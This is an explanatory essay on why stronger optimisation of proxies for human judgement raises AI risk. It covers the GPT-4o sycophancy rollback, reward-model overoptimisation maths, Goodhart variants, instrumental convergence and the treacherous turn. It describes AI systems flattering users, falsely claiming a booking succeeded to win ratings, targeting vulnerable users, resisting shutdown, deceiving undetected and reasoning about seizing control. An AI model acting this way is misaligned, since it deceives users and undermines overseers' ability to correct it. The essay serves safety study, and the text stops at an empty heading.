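# Optimisation pressure and danger: why pushing harder on a proxy for human judgement raises risk

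## What it means to optimise a proxy for human judgement

Optimising a *proxy* means selecting for high values of something measurable because what people really want, the *true objective*, is hard to measure. AI developers do this routinely. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so a company that makes a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) collects people's ratings of the model's answers, or trains a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. People working on AI safety have long worried that the harder a process pushes on any such proxy, the more likely dangerous behaviour becomes, even if the designers chose the proxy in good faith.

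### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to its model GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes one of the changes in the update as a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

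Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to confront her boss tonight. The true objective is advice that leaves her better off, but she rates the advice with a thumbs up or thumbs down a few seconds after reading it. If a developer trains a model on many such ratings to predict how the next user will respond, the prediction is a proxy for that user's judgement, which is itself a proxy for that user's interests.

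People's ratings differ from their interests for several ordinary reasons, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People enjoy validation, they rate an answer before its bad effects appear, and they often cannot see what the system did. In one of the paper's test settings, a simulated user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error the user cannot see. A chatbot that admits the error tends to get a bad rating, while one that claims success gets a good rating even though the user has no ticket.

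A *reward model* is trained to predict which output a person would prefer. It adds errors of its own because it is trained on only a finite number of human comparisons. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes two typical flaws: high scores for verbose, confident-sounding answers that help no more than plainer ones, and high scores for rare strings of text that happen to trigger artefacts of the reward model's training.

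A test that catches one of these errors can miss the other. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs ratings and usage. The users seemed to like it. Such a test can show that a model fails to please people, but it is unlikely to show that pleasing them was the wrong target. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway because of the user data, and later said this was the wrong call.

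Much of the research has the same limitation by design. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) acknowledges that human preferences can fail to capture what people care about, but does not address the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human and trained smaller reward models to copy it. Their experiments therefore measure how the copies fail, but cannot detect failures in human judgement itself.

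The GPT-4o case suggests that pushing harder on a proxy raises risk, but the evidence is not clear-cut, because OpenAI changed the mix of proxies and may not have pushed any harder overall. The company believes that several changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better proxy, though it still measures satisfaction.

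### Ways of applying pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n*, in which a developer draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. The *base distribution* is the distribution of answers the model would give without this selection. Best-of-n can compete with more complex methods. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, keeping the best of 64 answers worked better than training the model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites.

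Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to train the model itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These last steps repeat, and each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so the process can move much further from the base distribution than drawing more samples from a fixed model would.

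A planner applies optimisation pressure when it acts. It generates possible plans, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the plan with the highest score. If the scores come from a proxy, this is best-of-n applied to plans instead of paragraphs. Unlike a badly chosen paragraph, which needs a reader to act on it, a badly chosen plan changes the world directly.

Training a system to imitate works differently. The developer shows the model what people wrote or did and adjusts it to make those outputs more probable. This training doesn't reward the model for going beyond the examples. If people give a certain answer one time in a thousand, a perfect imitator does too, however highly some rating scheme might score that answer. RLHF developers also use imitation when they fine-tune a model on good examples, so ordinary chatbots are trained both to imitate and to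 optimise a proxy. Even the imitation step involves a little selection, since OpenAI describes its examples as "ideal responses" and somebody had to choose them.

### Counting pressure in bits

Comparing amounts of optimisation pressure requires a unit, and the usual starting point is *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. He starts with a set of possible outcomes, a baseline probability for each, and a ranking from worst to best. He then adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved. The smaller the total, the more the process has accomplished, and the base-2 logarithm of one over the total expresses this in bits. A result in the top half counts for 1 bit, one in the top quarter for 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result for about 20. He extends the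 measure to plans by asking how improbably good a plan's expected results are among all possible plans.

Keeping the best of 1,024 samples is a 1-in-1,024 selection. Since 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, that makes 10 bits.

The number of bits depends on the baseline. Ten bits of selection is a modest push when starting from a fluent language model, but even an ordinary sentence from that model is many more bits away from random strings of letters. The number also depends on which ranking is used. When a developer keeps the best of 1,024 answers according to a reward model, that is 10 bits of selection for the reward model's score, but it may be very few bits of selection for what the user needs.

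Readers of Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that the measure ignores how many trials a search took and how much effort each one took. One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits of output. In the first, the digits must be all ones or all zeros. In the second, they must form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can complete it. The song task scores lower but is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a searcher who could only try strings at random. On this view, bits measure how rare a result is, not the effort needed to produce it, and some readers would have preferred to keep the word "pressure" for that effort.

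Another comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* is more relevant to danger, because its example shows that a low bit count doesn't guarantee safety. In the example, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone. This scores about 1 bit, because a coin fails to land heads half the time anyway. Bits measure how far a process has moved up its own ranking, so they don't count effects outside that ranking, which is where most of the harm would be.

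### KL divergence

Most experiments report the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimised distribution and the base distribution. To calculate it, we divide each output's probability under the optimised distribution by its probability under the base distribution, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the optimised system produces. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

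For best-of-n the standard expression is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and for n = 1,024 it comes to 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. In bits that is roughly 8.6, which falls short of 10 even after the change of units.

The missing piece, almost exactly one nat, arises because best-of-n is less strict than a rule that keeps drawing until an answer lands in the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution, then returns that answer. Every answer the stricter rule can return becomes 1,024 times likelier than before, so the divergence is ln 1,024, which is 6.93 nats or exactly 10 bits. With best-of-n, all 1,024 draws miss the top 1/1,024 about 37% of the time, and the winner then comes from somewhat lower down. The selected answers are therefore more spread out, and the distribution moves less.

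The formula can be derived by giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new distribution to the old. The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over the best draws is −1/n, and substituting it gives the expression above.

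| Samples (n) | Rarity of selection | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.6 nats |
| 64 | 6 bits | 3.2 nats |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 10.0 nats |

Both columns grow with the logarithm of n, so each equal increase requires multiplying the number of samples, and developers who want more pressure turn to reinforcement learning. There they often train the model to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and they choose the value of β. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) restate the known solution, which multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. A smaller β applies more pressure. If one answer scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 7 when β is 1 and about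 55 when β is 0.5.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best-of-n formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula keeps increasing. The formula is close to exact when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, which is usually the case for paragraphs of prose but not for yes-or-no answers.

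Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing the proxy score or the true one. A small, well-aimed change could also alter behaviour substantially while adding very little divergence, so capping divergence may not keep a system safe.

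### Two strengths of the claim

The weaker claim about pressure is that pushing harder on an imperfect proxy eventually lowers quality. The familiar version is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Gao and colleagues found that their gold score first rose and then fell as selection on the copied score increased. *Over-optimisation* is the range in which the proxy score still rises while the true objective declines.

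The stronger form of the claim is that more pressure makes dangerous behaviour more likely. *Optimization & AI Risk*, a short forum post that describes itself as exploratory, states bluntly that too much optimisation "seems generally bad". Its example is a superintelligent genie that is asked to keep someone safe and locks him in a white room with soft walls.

Quality can collapse harmlessly, as when an over-optimised model pads its answers, and harm can grow while average quality looks fine. When Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up ratings, it learned to identify users who would approve of it encouraging their self-destructive behaviour, even when they were only 2% of all users. It behaved appropriately with the rest, so an average over all users would hardly have changed. Because the users and their weaknesses were simulated, the experiment shows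 that such targeting can arise but is weak evidence of how often it would.

The stronger claim also requires danger to increase with pressure, and the early evidence for this is less clear. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour grew more extreme during training, which is consistent with the claim, but it first appeared within a few rounds, so light pressure was enough to produce it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports mixed effects from best-of-n selection with the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. That model sometimes scored sycophantic answers higher than truthful ones, but selecting answers with it made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

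A footnote to *Optimization & AI Risk* raises the objection that the genie's fault may lie in a badly specified goal rather than in optimisation itself. The author replies that it seems to be a bit of both, which is about right. If the proxy matched the true objective everywhere, more pressure could only help, so both forms of the claim depend on the proxy being wrong somewhere and on selection finding those errors. Strong selection makes them easier to find. At 10 bits, it returns answers that the base model would have produced about once in a thousand tries, and at 20 bits, about once in a million. People who rate a model's ordinary answers will have seen few of the one-in-a-thousand answers and almost none of the one-in-a-million answers.

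## 1960 to 2014: the case that strong optimisation is dangerous by default

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), warned a meeting of American scientists that learning machines might outpace the people in charge of them. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what its makers put in. His counterexample was a draughts program that adjusted the weights on factors such as piece count and mobility to fit the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

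Wiener worried about machines' speed as much as their purpose. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from a war game, since gathering enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

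His warning therefore applies only if people can't step in. An off switch doesn't ensure that they can, because operators also need to know when to use it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

### Targets in economics and public policy

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection reposted on a central-banking blog, he calls this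 a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The usual explanation is that people respond to a target. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of its time. Chance may also have contributed, because the banks picked the measures with the steadiest record and some of that steadiness was presumably luck. The chosen measures would then have tended to be less steady afterwards, even if no bank or borrower had reacted.

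The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented similar ideas in Hungary a year earlier and published them as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). His examples include education contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test gains and taught the answers to specific test questions. Soviet factories made the heaviest nails they could when their targets were for total weight, and the smallest when their targets were for the number of items.

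Campbell's most serious case is the body count in Vietnam. The US military introduced it as a cautious measure to replace casualty estimates that were unbelievably large and impossible to verify. It included only bodies left on the battlefield, so it was more likely to be too low than too high. Then the military began to evaluate units by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell saw the massacre of civilians at My Lai as one result. The massacre had many causes, and this is his interpretation, but it shows how optimising a proxy chosen in good faith could lead to serious harm as well as make the proxy less accurate.

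### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option that looks best can lead to disappointment even when nobody games the estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one without bias, but with normally distributed errors of standard deviation one, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. On average that estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, even though the option is worth zero.

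Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but an analyst who chooses the option with the highest estimate favours those she has overestimated most. The expected overestimate grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million.

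The curse weakens when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give these values for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An error in the 2006 paper's original simulation understated the problem. For a gap of 1, the paper gave a disappointment of 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

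If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse causes disappointment but not harm, because the top-scoring option is still the best bet. The analyst should just expect less from it. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with a game involving ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest was 60, so a player who trusted them would take 45 coins instead of 50.

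Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. If true values vary around zero as much as the errors do, the analyst should halve every estimate. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post reasonably objected that the right prior isn't obvious. An analyst may have a track record to draw on for a familiar kind of investment, but may have none for a plan unlike any that people have tried.

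### From disappointment to danger

A plan can fall short of its estimate without hurting anyone. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect danger. He argued that systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal intact, improves its own abilities and gains resources. For example, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off because it couldn't win games while off.

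Philosophers now call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. They add that the thesis covers a wide variety of goals but not all, since a system whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money.

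In 2014 Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones its designers forgot to extreme values. Suppose a hospital has ten nurses to divide between admissions and the wards, and a planning system scores each division only by how quickly patients get through admissions. Patients need nurses in both places, so suppose the true value to them is the number in admissions multiplied by the number on the wards. With two nurses in admissions and eight on the wards, the true value is 16. Moving three nurses to admissions raises it to 25. Moving more keeps improving the score but lowers the true value, which reaches zero when all ten nurses are in admissions.

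The example works because admissions and wards compete for the same nurses. If the forgotten variable doesn't trade off against anything in the objective, optimising the objective creates no pressure to change it. Omohundro's point about resources implies that such trade-offs are much more likely, since a system that can use more land, energy or computing for its goal competes with people for resources they also need.

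Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these pieces together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to ends, so on this definition a very intelligent system need not care about anything worthwhile. The argument that emerged can be set out as follows:

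1. People give a system a goal, by programming or training, and in some situations that goal differs from the true objective.
2. The system searches for plans that achieve its goal. Stronger search reaches more extreme states, further from anything its designers checked, and so is more likely to reach states where the goal and the true objective come apart.
3. For most goals, a plan works better if it also secures resources and prevents people from interfering. A weak system overlooks such plans or fails to carry them out, while a strong one finds versions that succeed.
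4. The stronger the system, the less able people are to understand what it is doing and correct it in time.
5. In the states that the system finally brings about, little remains of what people wanted.
6. People build and deploy such a system before they have solved these problems.

If all six hold, the result is a catastrophe. "By default" means without special countermeasures. The goal need not get worse as the system gets stronger.

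The first premise can hold even when the trainer is careful. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky considers a trainer who rewards a system for answers he judges to be good. The system could learn to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the trainer will think correct. Both rules earn the same reward whenever his judgement is right, but the second earns more when he is mistaken, so a long enough training run favours it.

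### Why weak systems look safe

In the hospital example, a planner that could move only three nurses would have improved the hospital, and tests would have shown that better scores meant better care. A planner that could move all ten would have the same flawed objective, but the earlier tests would have given no sign of the result.

Weak systems also have fewer ways to do harm. Bales and colleagues mention a program that learned to steer a boat in circles in a racing game, collecting points without trying to win. It could do little in the game besides steer. Karnofsky imagines somebody asking an assistant with a web browser and access to a bank account to get them a great television at a great price. The assistant could deceive a seller or exploit a security hole, and either would be a logical step towards that modest aim.

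If an assistant sent deceptive emails, people would probably notice, and its developer would train it to stop. Karnofsky worries that this training reaches only the behaviour that somebody detects, so it also rewards deception that nobody notices. Bostrom had described an extreme version, the *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak because it predicts that people would otherwise correct it.

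This makes the safety record of weak systems poor evidence against the argument. It also makes the argument hard to test, because both sides would broadly predict a long run of good behaviour. Harmful behaviour at intermediate levels of optimisation would be more informative, provided researchers could show that it increased as the optimisation got stronger.

### Must small errors in values be disastrous?

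The premise that little of value survives rests on a claim known as the *fragility of value*. Yudkowsky argued that a future not steered by quite specific human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, and that getting those values even slightly wrong might lose everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has restated the claim using two agents whose values differ slightly. In his version, if someone optimises the future very intensely for one agent's values, the other should expect by default to find that future nearly worthless.

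Carlsmith doubts that this holds for every pair of values. Someone who mainly wants a universe without suffering could accept one full of paperclips or rocks. An agent that gave even modest weight to other people's wishes might leave them plenty. He also thinks the traditional example, an AI that wants only paperclips, is unfair because its goal is much more than slightly different from human values. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness or honesty might behave much as people hope in a wide range of situations.

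He still thinks the worry is serious under extreme optimisation. Agents with similar values who choose among ordinary options will mostly choose similar things, and it takes an extreme search to find options on which they strongly disagree. Fragility therefore depends partly on optimisation pressure, and nobody has worked out how much pressure it takes for a given difference in values to produce such disagreement.

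It also depends on how the things people value combine. The hospital lost everything because its value was a product, which is zero when either factor is zero. If its value had been the sum of the square roots of the two numbers, sending all ten nurses to admissions would have preserved about 71% of the best possible result. Human welfare probably works in both ways. People can live well without music but can't survive without oxygen, so an optimiser that left out the wrong variable could be fatal even if most values could be left out without disaster.

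Fragility matters in a different way to whether an AI would try to take control. Suppose a system could get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the world's resources, and would get nothing if it tried to seize the rest and failed. It would need better than a 99% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and expected almost none under human rule, would have reason to try at much worse odds. But if taking control were easy and nearly certain to work, even the first system might do it, so in that case the argument that an AI would take over doesn't depend on fragile values.

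### Power and ambition

Several critics reply that a flawed goal is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's own argument requires an AI's aims to be ambitious as well as unintended, and assumes that developers will keep pushing their systems to be more autonomous and ambitious. Bales and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that even if power is useful for most possible goals, it may not be useful for the goals that real systems end up with, because human intentions and training data will shape those goals.

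Some of the supposedly shared subgoals are also in doubt. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might not be able to control the goals of its improved successor. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, examined the subgoals one at a time and found that some are plausibly useful for most goals and others are not. But his analysis assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, so it has the same weakness that Goertzel sees in the original argument.

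Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at finding means to ends, but argue that a system dangerous to humanity would need a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

A more practical objection is that people design these systems and have strong commercial reasons not to build a catastrophic one. The reply is that developers can only remove behaviour they foresee or detect. Competition may also push them to deploy a system before they have checked it carefully.

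*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives the most developed answer to the objection about ambition. Barnett and Gillen start with the tasks people will want AI to do, such as curing cancer. These can be attempted through very many sequences of actions, but relatively few succeed, so the tasks require strong selection. Because nobody can specify the steps in advance, developers must specify an outcome and leave the system to find its way around unforeseen obstacles. Barnett and Gillen think a system able to do this will behave approximately as if it were pursuing outcomes, whether or not anyone designed it to.

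It will also have to learn new facts and skills along the way, which takes it further from the situations in its training. Training on behaviour can't determine which goal it will pursue in new situations, because many goals fit the same behaviour. Barnett and Gillen say that an AI that writes relatively simple code can be both safe and profitable, though it won't transform science. They are fairly confident in most of their individual claims but think some sections likely contain mistakes, possibly serious enough to change the conclusion.

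Their version moves the main fault from the objective that people write down to the goal that training leaves inside the system. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, goes further and argues that developers are nowhere near being able to cause a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they cannot reliably give an AI any particular goal. Its analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success but gave people, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people became clever enough to invent junk food. On this account, an AI can end up with its own proxies even when its designers chose the right objective, and its growing abilities make those proxies fail.

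Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem*, MIRI says its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's 2022 estimate of more than 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2070, and advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. Modest disagreements about the premises can produce large differences like these. A person who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 53% for all six, while someone who gives each 70% gets about 12%.

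## 2015 to 2018: how search finds a proxy's errors

One premise of the argument for catastrophe is that stronger search is more likely to reach states where a system's goal and the true objective diverge. In the years after *Superintelligence*, the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Garrabrant tried to explain why.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky called the mechanism *Goodhart's curse* because it combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one that somebody overestimated. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* describes a powerful agent that optimises a proxy U, which people hoped would match their true values V. An outcome can have a high U because it is good or because U overstates how good it is. A search for high U is therefore also a search for overstatement, even though nobody intended that.

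An agent can exploit errors in its score without intending to cheat. Arbital compares it to a genie that finds the loophole in a wish without being evil, because very high scores are unusually likely to lie in loopholes. Search can also find these errors without comparing options one by one. Gradient ascent changes a system in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the score, whether the increase comes from a real improvement or an error in the score.

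Searching for high proxy scores tends to lead to places where the proxy is unreliable. A more powerful agent searches a larger space, so it can find more of these places, including smaller loopholes.

Having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of people's values and improve it by learning is only a partial remedy. Arbital argues that the AI can learn only about T, the target its designers formally defined, so learning brings U closer to T but doesn't reduce any gap between T and V. Suppose the designers define human values as whatever human brains want, in some precise technical sense. At first the AI is unsure what this implies, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain and works out that the definition, as written, requires it to feed people heroin. Because it is now certain about T, it learns nothing more from shouting and loses the caution that protected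 people.

If designers made the AI permanently uncertain, so that no evidence could settle the question, it would learn nothing from people shouting. If it were cautious enough to avoid every error, it might never act, which would tempt its programmers to switch the caution off in cases that looked safe. The search could then exploit any mistake in their judgement of which cases were safe.

### Four ways a judge's score can fail

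Garrabrant separated Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in a 2017 post, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple formal model. All four can affect a human judge.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the true value plus noise. A tired examiner marks some essays too high and others too low, so the essay with the top mark is probably good, but its mark is probably too high. As with the optimizer's curse, the top-marked essay is still the best choice if the noise is similar for all the essays.

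In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was only a rough approximation. An examiner who has noticed that longer essays tend to be better may be right about essays of up to 2,000 words and wrong about one of 50,000. It can also happen because conditions change at the extreme, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge was built to measure. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) gives the example of an expert who can ordinarily judge a proposal for making AI safe, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

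The *causal* variant occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. With a human judge, even asking a question can be an intervention. In a comment on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, Manheim discusses measuring a person's sense of beauty by asking what they find beautiful. Repeated questions can change the person's answers through ordinary psychological biases, so the answers become a worse guide to their actual sense of beauty.

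The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with different goals. If an AI chooses the questions in Manheim's example, it may choose ones that exploit the person's biases. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them to collect the reward. An examiner creates a similar incentive if students find out which phrases he likes.

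More pressure affects the four variants differently. Under purely regressional error, the selected option keeps getting better on average, though by less than its score suggests. Under extremal error, the gains can turn into losses once selection leaves the familiar region. Manheim and Garrabrant say that extreme interventions can also do worse than moderate ones in the causal variant. In one of their adversarial models, even weak selection does damage, because the other agent has already arranged for high scores to serve its own goal. The danger in that case depends on the agent's efforts as well as on how hard the designers push.

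### How selection amplifies rare flaws

A flaw can be too rare to matter in ordinary use and still dominate the results of a search. Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates this with random numbers. If we draw one number from a standard normal distribution, it has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) If we draw a million, the largest will almost certainly exceed 4.

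His other example concerns small errors in the target. One rule picks the number furthest from 0.499 in a set of random numbers between 0 and 1, and another picks the number furthest from 0.501 in the same set. With ten numbers, the two rules pick the same one about 98% of the time. With a million, the first rule almost always picks a number very close to 1, and the second picks one very close to 0. The 0.002 difference between the targets hardly matters under weak selection but produces opposite results under strong selection.

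Garrabrant uses these examples to argue that AI safety needs some of the precision of mathematics. He says scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The scientist's standard is enough for many purposes. For example, the number 82,000 contains only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that no larger number does the same in bases 2 to 6, but a rough probability estimate suggests that none exists, and a search of all numbers up to 2,000 digits has found none. Garrabrant would bet on that evidence, but he wouldn't rely on the same kind of evidence for a system under strong optimisation, because a search could make the remaining 0.01% case almost certain to occur.

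One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the number puzzle, arguing that if no such number exists, building a superintelligence won't create one, and that some bets about AI safety may be equally secure. This is a fair limit on the argument, since search can amplify only flaws that exist somewhere in the space it searches. But it is hard to know whether a flaw is absent or just rare.

Garrabrant wants people to understand AI systems as thoroughly as they understand steam engines or rockets, and he thinks experiments are needed too. He isn't asking for certainty that an AI will be safe, which he considers an impossible standard.

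### A judge fooled once in a thousand answers

A small calculation shows how a rare flaw can reverse the benefits of selection. Suppose a developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Most answers are honest. An honest answer has a true value V, and the judge gives it a score of V + E, where V and the error E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in 1,000 fools the judge, who gives it a score of 10 although its true value is −20.

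The chance that all n answers are honest is 0.999ⁿ. In that case, the winner is simply the answer with the highest score. Honest scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of n averages √2 × m, where m is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, half of the winning score is true value and half is error, because V and E have the same variance, so the winner's expected true value is m/√2.

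If at least one answer fools the judge, a fooling answer wins. An honest answer could beat it only by scoring above 10, which happens less than once in a trillion draws. Putting the two cases together gives

expected true value = 0.999ⁿ × m/√2 − 20 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

For n = 100, m is about 2.51. The first part is 0.905 × 1.77, or 1.60, and the second is 20 × 0.095, or 1.90. Subtracting the second from the first gives an expected true value of about −0.3.

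| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the winner fools the judge | Average winning score | True value if all are honest | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.09 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.77 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 2.29 | −12 |

The expected true value peaks at about 0.91 when n is around 15, and becomes negative when n passes about 80. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The chance of a disaster starts to grow before average quality falls. At the peak, about 1.5% of winning answers fool the judge, compared with 0.1% of ordinary answers.

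Making the flaw rarer only delays the problem. If one answer in a million fooled the judge, drawing 1,000 answers would help, with an expected true value of about 2.3. But with a million draws, a fooling answer would again have a 63% chance of winning, and the expected true value would be about −11. Making the flaw 1,000 times rarer lets the developer draw 1,000 times as many answers, or apply about 10 more bits of selection, before the same problem returns.

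These figures are invented, and the size of the loss depends on the assumption that fooling answers are very harmful. If fooling answers were worth 0 instead of −20, the expected true value at n = 1,000 would be about 0.84, which is worse than at n = 100 but still better than with no selection. Selection makes fooling answers more common at the same rate in both versions, so whether it is dangerous depends on what those answers do.

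### What ordinary tests miss

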